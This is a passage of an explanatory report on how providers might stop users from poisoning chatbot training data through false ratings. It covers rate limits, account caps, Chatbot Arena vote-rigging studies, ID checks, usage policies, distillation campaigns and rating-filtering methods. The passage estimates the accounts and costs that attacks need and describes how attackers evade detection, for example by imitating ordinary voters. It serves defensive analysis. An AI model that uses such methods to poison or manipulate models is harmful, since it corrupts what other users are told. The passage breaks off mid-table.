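requests. It can manage a short burst but not a long one. A simpler limit that reset every minute would let it send 60 requests just before the reset and another 60 just after.

Providers apply several limits at once, and the customer has to stay within all of them. In OpenAI's example, a customer limited to 20 requests and 150,000 tokens a minute can reach the request limit with 20 tiny requests. Anthropic counts input and output tokens separately and leaves out cached input, which is stored from an earlier request. Both companies also restrict how fast traffic can grow. Once customers reach a million input tokens a minute, OpenAI advises them to increase traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes.

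The limits rise as customers spend more. The table gives the standard API limits for Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra in December 2026, and Google's spending limits from July. Google shows customers their request and token limits in its developer console.

| Provider and tier | Requests per minute | Tokens per minute | Spending limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Start | 4,000 | 500,000 in, 100,000 out | $500 a month |
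| Anthropic, Build | 10,000 | 1.5 million in, 300,000 out | $1,000 a month |
| Anthropic, Scale | 13,000 | 4 million in, 800,000 out | $200,000 a month |
| OpenAI, Build | 5,000 | 1 million | Set for each organisation |
| OpenAI, Launch | 10,000 | 4 million | Set for each organisation |
| OpenAI, Grow | 15,000 | 40 million | Set for each organisation |
| Google, Tier 1 | In the console | In the console | $10 per 10 minutes; $250 billing cap |
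| Google, Tier 2 | In the console | In the console | $200 per 10 minutes; $2,000 billing cap |
| Google, Tier 3 | In the console | In the console | $200 per 10 minutes; billing cap from $20,000 to over $100,000 |

Few customers could afford to use these limits in full. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a price of $10 per million input tokens, so a customer in the lowest paid tier who sent a million tokens every minute would pay $600 an hour.

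New customers start with lower limits. Anthropic may put them in an Evaluation tier until they have some history, which it describes as a way to prevent fraud and abuse. Google's Tier 3 requires $1,000 in payments and a 30-day wait after the first payment. The wait slows down anyone who wants many high-limit accounts quickly, because paying more doesn't shorten it.

On consumer plans, paying Claude users have one allowance that resets every five hours and another that resets weekly. Long conversations and demanding models use up both faster. ChatGPT's free users can send unlimited everyday text messages, "subject to safeguards against abuse", according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*. File uploads and image creation are still limited. Limits are much tighter where answers cost more to produce. For example, OpenAI gives users on its cheaper business plan 15 messages a month with GPT-6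 Pro.

All three companies say their API limits prevent abuse, share capacity fairly and keep the service running. OpenAI's example of abuse is someone flooding the API with requests to disrupt it. None of the three lists protecting training data as a reason.

Most of the changes seem to be due to computing capacity, so these limits aren't a dependable defence against poisoning. Anthropic announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it had doubled the five-hour limits of its coding tool Claude Code after a deal for more computing power. OpenAI removed the five-hour limits on ChatGPT Work and its coding agent Codex, then brought them back for Plus subscribers in August 2026 to manage its computing resources, according to Android Authority's *Bad news* (2026).

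### Why these limits barely affect training data

API customers have the highest limits, but OpenAI has loosened its limits for consumers, who supply much of the training data. In August 2026, it announced the end of the cap on text chats for its Free and Go plans (Help Net Security, *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users*, 2026).

A higher rate limit does not necessarily let a user contribute more training data. An organisation that can send 5,000 requests a minute could send 250 in three seconds, but by default none would be used for training. A free ChatGPT user might take a week to write 250 prompts and rate the answers, but all of them could be used.

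This mismatch is reasonable if the API limits have other purposes. They protect servers from overload and slow attempts to copy a model by distillation, although some of these attempts have used many accounts. Copying a model takes a huge number of answers, while poisoning one may take a few hundred. A message limit low enough to stop a poisoner would also stop ordinary people who use a chatbot all day at work.

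Companies that build products on someone else's model need limits of their own. OpenAI applies its API limits to organisations and projects, not to the people who use a customer's product. If a shop collects ratings from its chatbot's users and trains a private copy of the model on those ratings, OpenAI's limits won't stop one shopper from supplying most of them. OpenAI advises companies that build on its models to limit each user's daily, weekly or monthly usage, and to block or manually review anyone who exceeds the limit.

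### How many accounts an attacker needs

An invented example compares a limit on messages with a cap on the ratings that training uses. It makes these assumptions:

- The training pool holds one million honest ratings, counted after any cap.
- One account can rate 50 answers a day.
- The attack needs either a fixed number of poisoned ratings, between 250 and 1,000, or a 2% share of the pool. The range is a guess based on the small-model experiments described earlier.
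- If the provider has a cap, training uses at most five ratings from each account.

For the 2% share, the number of poisoned ratings x has to satisfy

x / (1,000,000 + x) = 0.02,

which gives about 20,400.

| What the attack needs | Time with one account and no cap | Accounts with a cap of five |
|---|---|---|
| 250 ratings | 5 days | 50 |
| 1,000 ratings | 20 days | 200 |
| 2% of the pool, about 20,400 ratings | 408 days | About 4,080 |

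Halving the message limit would only double the times in the middle column, and a patient attacker with one account could still finish the smallest attack in ten days. The attacker can't get around the cap on ratings by waiting, provided the cap covers the whole pool and doesn't reset daily. So for a provider that trains on months of stored data, capping the ratings used per person matters far more than limiting messages.

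Message limits matter more when a product retrains every few hours on new data. If each account can rate 50 answers a day, it can submit at most 50 ratings in a five-hour training cycle, so an attacker who needed 250 ratings in one cycle would need five accounts. The limit helps less if small effects add up from one cycle to the next.

The cap also removes honest ratings. Suppose 100,000 people had each left ten ratings, for the original million. A cap of five would leave 500,000, and the attacker would need about 2,040 accounts for a 2% share, half as many as in the table. Lowering the cap to one wouldn't change that figure, because once every honest user has reached the cap, the attacker needs to control about 2% of the accounts in the pool. But if an attack needs a fixed 250 ratings, lowering the cap from five to one would raise the number of accounts required from 50 to 250.

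Opening 50 accounts may not be hard. If each account cost $1, the smallest attack would cost $50 and the largest about $4,080. At $20 per account, the same attacks would cost $1,000 and about $82,000. The cap therefore needs some check that makes extra accounts expensive.

### Vote rigging on Chatbot Arena

The closest measurements come from Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The votes change a ranking rather than a model's weights, but an attacker faces much the same problem in both cases, which is to supply enough false judgements without being noticed.

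In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang and colleagues (2025) simulated attacks on an offline copy of the site with about 1.7 million real votes. They trained a simple program to recognise a chosen model from the words in its answers, and it was more than 95% accurate for most models. The simulated attacker voted for or against the chosen model whenever it seemed to be one of the two being compared, and otherwise didn't vote.

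| Change in the chosen model's rank | Rigged votes | Prompts sent |
|---|---|---|
| 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker had to send roughly 55 to 65 prompts for each vote because the site picks the models at random. A prompt limit would therefore slow this attack greatly. At 50 prompts a day, one account would need 900 days to move the second-placed model to first. Someone poisoning a chatbot doesn't need these extra prompts, because every answer comes from the model they want to change and they can rate each one.

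Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that the attacker doesn't have to wait for the chosen model to appear. The site gives each model a score, and the expected chance that a model with score a beats one with score b is

1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)).

A lead of 100 points, for example, corresponds to a 64% chance of winning. The site calculates all the scores together from all the votes, so a vote between two other models can lower a rival's score and let the chosen model overtake it. In an idealised test with 20,000 new votes, rigging only the chosen model's matches raised it by about four places on average, while rigging every match raised it by about ten. In a smaller, more realistic simulation with 25 models and about 23,000 votes, rigging every match raised the chosen model by three to five places on average, depending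 on whether the attacker had the past votes or only the public scores.

These numbers are a poor guide to how many ratings it takes to change a model's weights. Models near the top can have almost equal scores, so a small number of votes may swap their positions. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing the most influential 0.003% of the votes could change the rankings. The 696 votes that moved a model to first place were 0.04% of all votes, but they equalled about 3.5% of the votes that model had already received. As with a false claim about a small company, the attacker's share of the relevant data was much larger than their share of all the data.

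#### Costs and defences

Huang and colleagues estimate the cost of an attack as

⌈N/m⌉ · a + N · b + d,

where N is the number of prompts or votes, m the most that one account may send, a the price of an account, b the price of each prompt or vote, and d the one-off cost of building the program that recognises the model. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of accounts. Without any defences, one account is enough and the total is about $440, almost all of it for d. The real site has always had some defences, so attacking it would cost more.

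If each account could send only 100 prompts and cost $5 (both figures are invented), the 45,000 prompts in the second row of the table would need 450 accounts and add $2,250. The two studies considered these defences:

| Defence | Effect on the attacker | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Login with an existing email, phone or social-media account | Makes each account more expensive; effect not measured | Little effort, but people may vote differently when they aren't anonymous |
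| A limit per account | Requires more accounts; effect not measured | If set at the median, about half of users would run into it |
| A CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop bots, at every vote | Adds a charge for each vote; effect not measured | A puzzle each time |
| Not counting repeated prompts | Adds an estimated $2.20 per prompt, or $99,000 for 45,000 | Votes on common questions stop counting |
| Suspending an account that casts the same vote 100 times running | Removed 80% of the gain from one simple attack | Very little |
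| Comparing each account's votes with those of ordinary users | Caught crude attacks but missed careful ones | About 1% of honest users wrongly flagged |
| Discarding votes that contradict the current scores | Cut a gain of ten places to six at the strictest setting | Loses honest votes for weaker models |

The $99,000 estimate is probably too high. It is based on the attacker retraining the recognition program for every new prompt, but Min and colleagues built one that still worked on prompts that were not in its training data.

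To compare an account with ordinary users, the software calculates how likely an honest user would be to cast that account's votes, then does the same for many simulated honest users. It flags the account if its votes are less likely than those of 99% of the simulated users. By design, this wrongly flags about one honest user in a hundred, or 10,000 people on a site with a million voters. When Min and colleagues adapted their attack to this test by imitating ordinary voting, the detection rate fell to 20%, and the attack lost less than 15% of its effect.

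Checks on accounts work less well when an attacker has several accounts, so Min and colleagues tried discarding individual votes. But if one model is expected to beat another 71% of the time, the strictest version of their filter discards every vote for the weaker model, even those from people with good reason to prefer its answer. A chatbot provider that used a similar rule would lose some of its most valuable ratings, such as a thumbs down from the rare expert who notices that a popular answer is wrong.

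These measures can make an attack more expensive, but they wouldn't stop a rich attacker who hired real people to vote, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. When their study appeared, Chatbot Arena knew of no attempt to manipulate its ranking. Careless votes by real people can also move a ranking, and a login or a CAPTCHA doesn't prevent them. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* cites a study in which replacing 10% of the votes with arbitrary ones moved two models by up to five places.

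### Phone, payment and identity checks

A per-account cap limits each person only if extra accounts are hard to open. Asking for a phone number is the mildest check that makes them harder to open. Most honest users already have a number, so the check takes them a minute. But it shuts out people who have no phone of their own, and it puts off those who don't want their number attached to conversations about their health or marriage.

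A payment card is harder to obtain in bulk, and the bank has usually checked the owner's identity. But requiring one would exclude most of the people who use a free chatbot because it is free. If the provider counted only paying users' ratings, the model would learn the preferences of people willing to pay for it.

Checking identity documents is the most reliable account check, but also the most intrusive. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company asks for a physical, government-issued photo ID, and sometimes a live selfie, when users want certain capabilities or during routine checks. Organisations must also give their legal name, address and registration number. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images, which Anthropic can view when necessary, such as during an appeal. Anthropic says it doesn't train models on this data.

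Honest users can fail such a check because of a blurry photo or an expired passport. Anthropic also rejects digital driving licences, student cards and temporary paper IDs, so someone waiting for a replacement passport may have no ID it accepts.

Some users disliked the checks from the start. TechRadar reported in April 2026 that they worried the company would store their data and use it for other purposes. In June, Techzine pointed out that the data could include a scan of the ID, a photo or video, and measurements of the user's face. If face measurements leak, the user can't change them as they would a password.

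Techzine suggested a motive unrelated to poisoning. The US government had blocked foreign users from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models because it couldn't immediately verify who its users were. A provider may therefore already hold identity data for other reasons when it starts to think about ratings. Anthropic also rewards verification by removing the five-hour limit for verified accounts on its Ultra plan.

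Some checks reveal less about the user. For example, Anthropic lets users confirm that they are adults with a selfie instead of a document, and a company called Yoti estimates their age from it. But an age estimate can't show that two accounts belong to different people. A provider needs to know that to enforce a cap on ratings, though it doesn't need to know either person's name.

Account linking uses data the provider already has to group accounts that appear to belong to one person, for instance because they share a payment card, phone number or device. The groups will sometimes be wrong. A family may share a card, and everyone at a university may appear to use the same internet address, so thousands of students would share a single per-address limit.

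The damage from such a mistake depends on how the provider treats linked accounts. If it bans them, a family of four loses access to the chatbot. If it applies one cap of five ratings to the whole group, the family can still chat, and training uses five of its ratings instead of up to twenty. Because a shared cap harms honest users so little, the provider can link accounts on weaker evidence than it would need for a ban.

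A provider that removes user IDs from ratings before training, as Anthropic does, can still link accounts if it applies the per-person cap before removing the IDs. It then has to track how many ratings each person has contributed for as long as those ratings stay in the pool, but it doesn't have to pass anyone's identity to the people or software that train the model.

How strictly a provider should check accounts also depends on how much influence a rating has. If ratings only help rank candidate answers, as at Meta, a phone number and a cap on ratings are probably enough. A provider that uses ratings directly to update the model's weights has more reason to count only those from accounts with a payment history. Requiring a passport from everyone who rates an answer would be hard to justify in either case and would leave the provider with few ratings to learn from.

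## Writing and enforcing usage policies

A usage policy sets out what users may do with a service and lets the provider warn, restrict or ban those who break the rules. Neither OpenAI's consumer terms nor Anthropic's usage policy mentions false ratings or data poisoning, so both companies would have to rely on a more general clause to act against a user who did either. Detecting that user would be harder than finding a clause that applies. Distillation, in which a company trains its own model on a rival's answers, usually takes far more queries than poisoning and is easier to detect, but bans have not stopped it.

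### What the rules forbid

The table compares OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) for consumers, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* effective November 12, 2026, and Google's general terms of service. The quotations from Google's terms come from ConductAtlas, a site that compares companies' terms.

| Conduct | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing limits or safeguards | No; the clause names rate limits | Only with prior authorisation | No; adversarial prompts only in Google's own testing programmes |
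| Automated access | No automatic extraction of data or answers | No automated account creation or spam | No spam |
| Multiple accounts | No sharing of accounts; no stated limit on how many a person may hold | Not to avoid detection or get around safeguards, and not after a ban | No fake accounts |
| Interfering with the service | No | No interfering with its restrictions or guardrails | No |
| Training on the model's answers | Not for models that compete with OpenAI | Not for any AI model without authorisation | Not for machine-learning models or related technology |
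| False ratings | No specific rule | No specific rule | "Fake reviews" is the closest example |

Providers' rules differ most on training. Someone who wants to train a spam filter on Claude's answers needs Anthropic's permission, but could use ChatGPT's answers because a spam filter doesn't compete with OpenAI. Google's general terms restrict training about as broadly as Anthropic's, while ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service* describes a narrower ban on developing competing models. When SpaceXSI was called xAI, its consumer terms also barred people from using its answers to build competing models or services.

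The feedback clause in OpenAI's terms lets the company use feedback without restriction or payment, but doesn't require users to give honest feedback. Anthropic asks users to report inaccurate, biased or harmful answers with the thumbs-down button, but has no rule against pressing it in bad faith. It forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models", so it can ban a user for insulting Claude at length, but it has no explicit rule against misleading Claude.

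Anthropic's closest rule forbids using Claude to plant misleading content in the sources from which search engines or AI systems draw answers. It covers an attacker who has Claude write web pages for crawlers to collect, but not one who clicks thumbs up on responses. The rule is in a new section on deceptive campaigns. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that the company had seen state media, propaganda offices and commercial firms use Claude to run networks of fake accounts and news sites. Anthropic also forbids using its agents to manipulate online polls and voting systems, which would cover rigging Chatbot Arena with Claude's help.

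General clauses could fill the gap. OpenAI may suspend anyone whose use "could cause risk or harm to OpenAI, our users, or anyone else", which is broad enough to cover almost any poisoning attempt. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* gives "manipulating the model to contravene our policies" as an example of getting around safety filters. This might cover ratings meant to make a model drop its safeguards, but it is unlikely to cover a thumbs up for a false claim about a small company.

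An explicit rule against dishonest ratings would give a provider firmer grounds for banning users, but it would have to separate lies from mistakes and protests. Suppose 300 patients with a rare disease agree to click thumbs down whenever a chatbot recommends a treatment that harmed them. They are coordinating to change the model, and they may be right about the treatment. A rule against using extra accounts to get around a cap on ratings would be easier to apply, because a provider has a better chance of finding out how many accounts someone has than what they believe.

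### From a flagged message to a ban

Enforcement usually starts with automated classifiers. Some, including Anthropic's, can block an answer immediately, though Anthropic says a block doesn't by itself mean the user broke a rule. Others flag material for later review. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, the company keeps prompts and answers from the Gemini API for 55 days to look for violations.

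A person may then check what the software flagged. At Google, authorised employees can read the material and confirm or correct the classification. This check matters because a crime writer's question about forged passports can look much like a forger's. Google may also manually review a customer's project if suspicious activity continues.

If staff confirm a violation in the Gemini app, Google notifies the user in the app or by email, and repeated violations can have further consequences. For business customers, Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* describes an extra step in which staff may ask the customer for an explanation. Customers may lose access if they don't fix the problem or if their abuse is severe or repeated.

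Anthropic can enforce its usage policy with a warning, throttling (slowing down someone's use), other limits, suspension or termination. It doesn't promise to try milder measures first. Claude and ChatGPT users can appeal a ban.

A provider's last resort is legal action. OpenAI's terms for US users send most disputes to a private arbitrator, but they allow either side to ask a court to stop abuse of the service. A court order is little use against someone whose name the provider doesn't know, or who lives in a country where the order can't be enforced.

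In the second half of 2024, Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts, received 36,000 appeals and reversed 1,500 bans, according to its *Platform Security* (2025). About 4% of appeals succeeded. In the second half of 2025, it received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, a success rate of about 3%.

Those low rates may mean that Anthropic rarely bans the wrong people, or that few of the people it wrongly bans appeal. In the first period there was only about one appeal for every 30 bans, and someone who has lost a free account may find it easier to open another than to appeal. The totals also combine every kind of violation, so they don't show whether Anthropic has ever banned anyone for dishonest ratings.

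### Why a poisoned rating is hard to police

Most classifiers are built to detect harmful content, and a poisoned rating may contain none. Suppose an attacker asks a chatbot to repeat a false sentence about an invented animal and clicks thumbs up when it does. A teacher who wants wrong answers for a quiz might make the same request and also click thumbs up. Both users are allowed to make the request and rate the answer, and the log doesn't show their different purposes.

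Attacks on code are no easier to recognise, because many more programmers will approve of insecure code by accident than on purpose.

The provider can look for patterns across accounts instead, but poisoners are so rare that even a good test would mostly flag honest people. Suppose a million honest people rate answers and the provider's test wrongly flags 1% of them, as the test for Chatbot Arena does. If an attacker controls another 50 accounts and the test catches 90% of those, it flags 45 of the attacker's accounts and 10,000 honest users. Banning everyone flagged would remove about 222 honest users for each attacking account. To ban fewer honest users than attacking accounts, the test would have to wrongly flag fewer than 45 of the million honest users.

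As with linked accounts, leaving the suspicious ratings out of training is a better response than a ban, and the provider doesn't have to prove intent. A ban makes more sense when there is other evidence, such as dozens of accounts sharing a stolen payment card.

### What distillation shows about bans

Distillation, in which a company uses another company's model to help train its own, is the best-documented test of these policies. Unlike poisoning, it leaves the model that answers the queries unchanged. But a company distilling a model against the provider's wishes, like a poisoner, needs accounts, and each of its messages can look innocent.

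In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies to politically sensitive questions that would pass censorship |
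| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning by agents, use of tools, coding and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents and use of tools |

DeepSeek used Claude as a reward model by having it score answers against a set of criteria. DeepSeek also prompted Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which produced examples for teaching a model to reason.

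Anthropic noticed the campaigns through their volume and repetition. A single request for expert data analysis is not suspicious, but hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of one such prompt tens of thousands of times. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. Anthropic traced the campaigns using IP addresses and request metadata. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

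This account comes only from Anthropic, which described its evidence but did not publish the underlying records. Other companies have reported similar activity. According to Just Security, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API as early as 2024, and Google found similar attempts against Gemini.

Bans did not end the campaigns. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services, which resell access through large networks of accounts. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation queries with other customers' ordinary requests. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

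In September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. They named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies in Anthropic's account. The agencies said the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, in breach of the providers' terms. When a provider blocked one route, the companies' software could automatically switch to another.

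Chinese officials had already responded to this complaint at private talks in Chengdu in July. They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments, according to a US official quoted in the Reuters article *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* reports that the Chinese Embassy in Washington had denied earlier US accusations.

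Distillation is not itself illegal, and American companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is over whose answers a company may use and how it gets them. A provider's terms can make distillation a breach of contract, and using fake accounts or stolen payment details may raise separate legal questions. Anthropic's complaint drew some scepticism because of the company's own past. PC Gamer's *Anthropic says it has identified thousands of fraudulent accounts* noted that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it pirated books.

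Sources also disagree about how much the distillation helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Small projects would be much harder to detect than these campaigns. AsiaOne describes a 2024 paper by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and made 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's models. The researchers published their work, but a single busy account could collect that many answers without standing out. Poisoning may take even fewer interactions. The campaigns Anthropic described involved about 64,000 times as many exchanges as an attack with 250 ratings would.

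A large network of accounts could also survive very effective enforcement. If a poisoner had 20,000 accounts and the provider counted five ratings from each, there would be 100,000 poisoned ratings. Finding 95% of the accounts and discarding their ratings would still leave 5,000. To leave fewer than 250, the provider would have to find more than 99.75% of the accounts. Few poisoners could afford such a network, and the distillers' accounts included API accounts, whose traffic providers don't normally use for training. But the example shows why a provider can't judge its defences by how many accounts it bans.

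When a provider bans a poisoner, it can also delete any of the poisoner's ratings that it hasn't yet trained on, whereas a ban can't take back the answers a distiller already has. If it takes ten days to catch a poisoner, a provider that trains every few months will probably still have time to delete the ratings, but one that retrains every five hours will have completed 48 rounds of training.

A ban keeps an account's existing ratings out of training only if the provider also removes them from the training pool. A provider that separates ratings from user IDs would therefore have to keep the two linked until shortly before training, which somewhat reduces users' privacy.

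The US agencies also recommend giving suspected distillers subtly altered answers that are less useful for training. But if the software wrongly flags an honest customer, that customer will get worse answers without knowing why. A ban is harsher, but the customer knows about it and can appeal.

### What researchers may test

Researchers who want to attack a commercial model generally need permission. Anthropic allows people to bypass its safeguards only with prior authorisation, and Google allows adversarial prompts within its safety and bug-testing programmes. OpenAI's consumer terms contain no exception for research. Anthropic also adjusts safeguards for verified users working in cybersecurity and the life sciences, but these programmes change what the model will answer, not what it learns from ratings.

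Permission to test jailbreaks shouldn't automatically extend to poisoning, because successful poisoning would change the model for everyone, including people who never agreed to take part. Even an unsuccessful test would leave false ratings in the training pool unless the provider knew which ones to remove.

Researchers have therefore worked on models that nobody else was using. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel and colleagues planted false claims in an open-weight model, and Souly and colleagues trained a private copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Researchers are losing the second option because OpenAI is closing that service to customers.

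The rules against distillation can also hinder research. A researcher might collect Claude's answers, add some false ratings and train a small open-weight model on them to see what it learns. Read literally, Anthropic's policy requires permission for this even if the researcher never releases the model. OpenAI's narrower rule would probably allow the same experiment with ChatGPT's answers, as long as the researcher didn't collect them automatically.

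A provider could solve most of these problems by running the test itself. Outside researchers would write the poisoned ratings, and the provider would label them, mix them into a copy of its real data, train a checkpoint that it never releases, and delete the ratings afterwards. This would show whether a few hundred false ratings still affect a model when mixed with millions of honest ones, which small experiments can't show. The provider would still need to know who the researchers were. Anthropic found that distillers often set up fraudulent accounts through its security research programmes, and has tightened its checks on applicants.

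## Screening the data and testing the retrained model

To stop poisoned ratings, a provider can remove them before training or test the retrained model for their effects before release. Both are hardest when the attack concerns an obscure subject, because few honest ratings contradict the poisoned ones and few testers think to ask about it.

Suppose a training pool holds a million honest ratings and 300 poisoned ones. An attacker who wants a chatbot to state a false claim about a small company submitted the poisoned ratings, 30 from each of ten accounts. Only 40 of the honest ratings concern that company. The percentages and weights in the table are illustrative assumptions.

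| Step | Poisoned ratings caught | Honest ratings lost | Poisoned left | Honest left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before screening | – | – | 300 | 1,000,000 |
| Remove spam and flagged chats | 10% | 2% | 270 | 980,000 |
| Remove answers that the prompt dictated | 60% | 1% | 108 | 970,000 |
| Remove clusters of near-identical conversations | 50% | 0.5% | 54 | 965,000 |
| Count at most three ratings per account | 24 ratings | 20% | 30 | 772,000 |
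| Weight by reliability: 0.5 for poisoned ratings, 0.9 for honest ones | – | – | Equal to 15 | Equal to 695,000 |

The attacker's share of the whole pool falls from 0.03% to about 0.002%. But the same steps also reduce the weight of the 40 honest ratings of the company to that of about 28, so the attacker's share of the company's ratings falls only from 88% to 35%.

The table assumes that the filters are independent, which is optimistic because an attacker who gets past one will probably get past the next. If the first three steps together caught only 60% of the 300 poisoned ratings, 120 would reach the cap. The cap would still reduce them to 30, because ten accounts can contribute at most three each. It works without identifying which ratings are dishonest, but it would remove nothing if the attacker had spread the 300 ratings over 100 accounts.

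### Filtering the conversations

The simplest filter removes automated traffic, empty chats and conversations that a safety classifier has flagged. Public chatbots receive a lot of this material. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) examined people's messages to Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. Paid workers judged 31% of the messages to be poor quality, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate. This filter will miss a politely worded false claim about a company. It will also discard some useful complaints, since people swear at chatbots that break their code.

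The next filter flags prompts that supply their own answer, for example by counting the word sequences that the prompt and answer share. This catches the simplest attack in *LLM Hypnosis*, in which the prompt contains the false sentence. It misses users who lead the model to a claim indirectly over several messages, and it wrongly flags people who ask for proofreading or quiz questions. In the example, it flags 162 poisoned ratings and about 9,800 honest ones, so a reviewer would have to read about 60 conversations to find each poisoned one.

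To find near-identical conversations, software converts each one into a list of numbers and groups conversations with similar lists. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When Hillel and colleagues tried their prompts on GPT-5, it wrote the false sentence 43% of the time. At that rate, an attacker would need about 700 attempts to collect 300 poisoned ratings. The search should include conversations that nobody rated, because the failed attempts would also be in the logs.

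Clusters also form when a class of students gets the same homework or a group of patients campaigns against bad medical advice. *CoSimRec* (2026), a simulation study of coordinated posts in recommendation systems, advises using signs of coordination to slow content down or send it for checking instead of suppressing it automatically. Its reason is that civic campaigns, fan groups and emergency responses also look coordinated. A provider could apply this by counting a cluster as only a few ratings until someone has looked at it.

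### Capping and weighting each person's ratings

Even a cap of one rating per account can fail when few people have rated an item. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) simulated attacks on Community Notes, where users of the social network X rate explanatory notes attached to posts. Each new attacker-controlled account added one rating to a note awaiting a decision. Five accounts were enough to get 2.1% of the notes published, 10 to get 32.1% published, and 20 to get 69.5% published.

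Coordinated raters can also suppress good contributions. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) found in simulations that about 20% of raters, acting together, could block every deserving note they targeted. In both studies the ratings decide what the system publishes and don't change a model's weights, but the small company, with only 40 honest ratings, is vulnerable in much the same way.

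A provider could therefore set a minimum for each subject as well as a maximum for each person. If it ignored ratings on any subject that fewer than 50 unconnected people had rated, it would ignore all the ratings of this company, and they would not change the model. However, the model would also stop learning from users about rare subjects, where it probably makes many of its mistakes.

Weighting ratings by reliability means judging each rater by their record. Ju and colleagues tested an early form of this in 2022. They trained a small classifier to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using labels from simulated users. Half the users were honest and half were trolls, who gave the wrong label 80% of the time in the main test. The researchers split the data into parts, trained the classifier on all but one, and used it to predict the labels in the remaining part. They treated a user's label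 as suspicious if it disagreed with the prediction. They then removed suspicious examples, users with too many of them, or both.

| Training data | Errors, all users honest | Errors, half ordinary trolls | Errors, half trolls who mark subtle unsafe messages as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Suspicious examples removed | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Suspicious users removed | 6% | 23% | 38% |
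| Both removed | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| All troll data removed, using the answer key | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Against ordinary trolls, removing both worked best. It found 83% of the bad examples, but only 54% of what it removed was bad.

The last column shows the case closest to a poisoning attack, where all three kinds of removal made the classifier worse. Ju and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages, so the software had nothing to compare the trolls' labels with. The same problem arises when someone makes a false claim about a company that hardly anyone else has rated.

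Newer methods weight every rating instead of keeping or deleting it. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate the probability w that a person's choice between two answers is correct:

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)).

Here p is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the choice being right, and η is the person's reliability. The software starts with a guess for η, calculates w for each choice, updates η to the average of that person's w values, and repeats this as the model learns. If the model assigns a choice a probability of 0.2, w is 0.69 when the person's reliability is 0.9 and 0.27 when it is 0.6. When w is below one half, training pushes the model towards the opposite choice.

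The formula is also weak when the model leans neither way about the small company, because p is then 0.5 and the weight w equals the rater's reliability η. An attacker who has earned a reliability of 0.95 by rating easy answers honestly would get a weight of 0.95 for a false rating.

Cao and colleagues tested the method on a dataset with 227 identified annotators. The share of comparisons won on the AlpacaEval 2 test rose from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B. These gains come from handling honest disagreement and carelessness. The researchers did not test the method against coordinated attackers.

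*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that can give a rater's feedback a negative weight, so the model learns from the reverse of what a consistently dishonest rater reports. In synthetic tests where most raters were reliable, the method correctly determined which way to read the feedback about 99% of the time. The researchers also tested it on simulated robots, but not on language models. The method would do little against a rater who lies about one company and is honest about everything else.

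Some defences do not need a record of who gave each rating. In *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), two reward models filter each other's training data. This raised the score on RewardBench, a test for reward models, by up to 9.94 points when 40% of the preferences were noise.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, don't try to identify false ratings at all. They remove the K pairs of answers that would change training most if someone had reversed the preference. These are the pairs whose two answers differ most, so the software can find them without knowing which answer people preferred. In the main experiment, the attacker reversed 48,000 of 160,000 preferences. The researchers measured how far each trained model ended up from one trained on clean data:

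| Attack | Comparison method | Removing K pairs | Reducing their weight |
|---|---|---|---|
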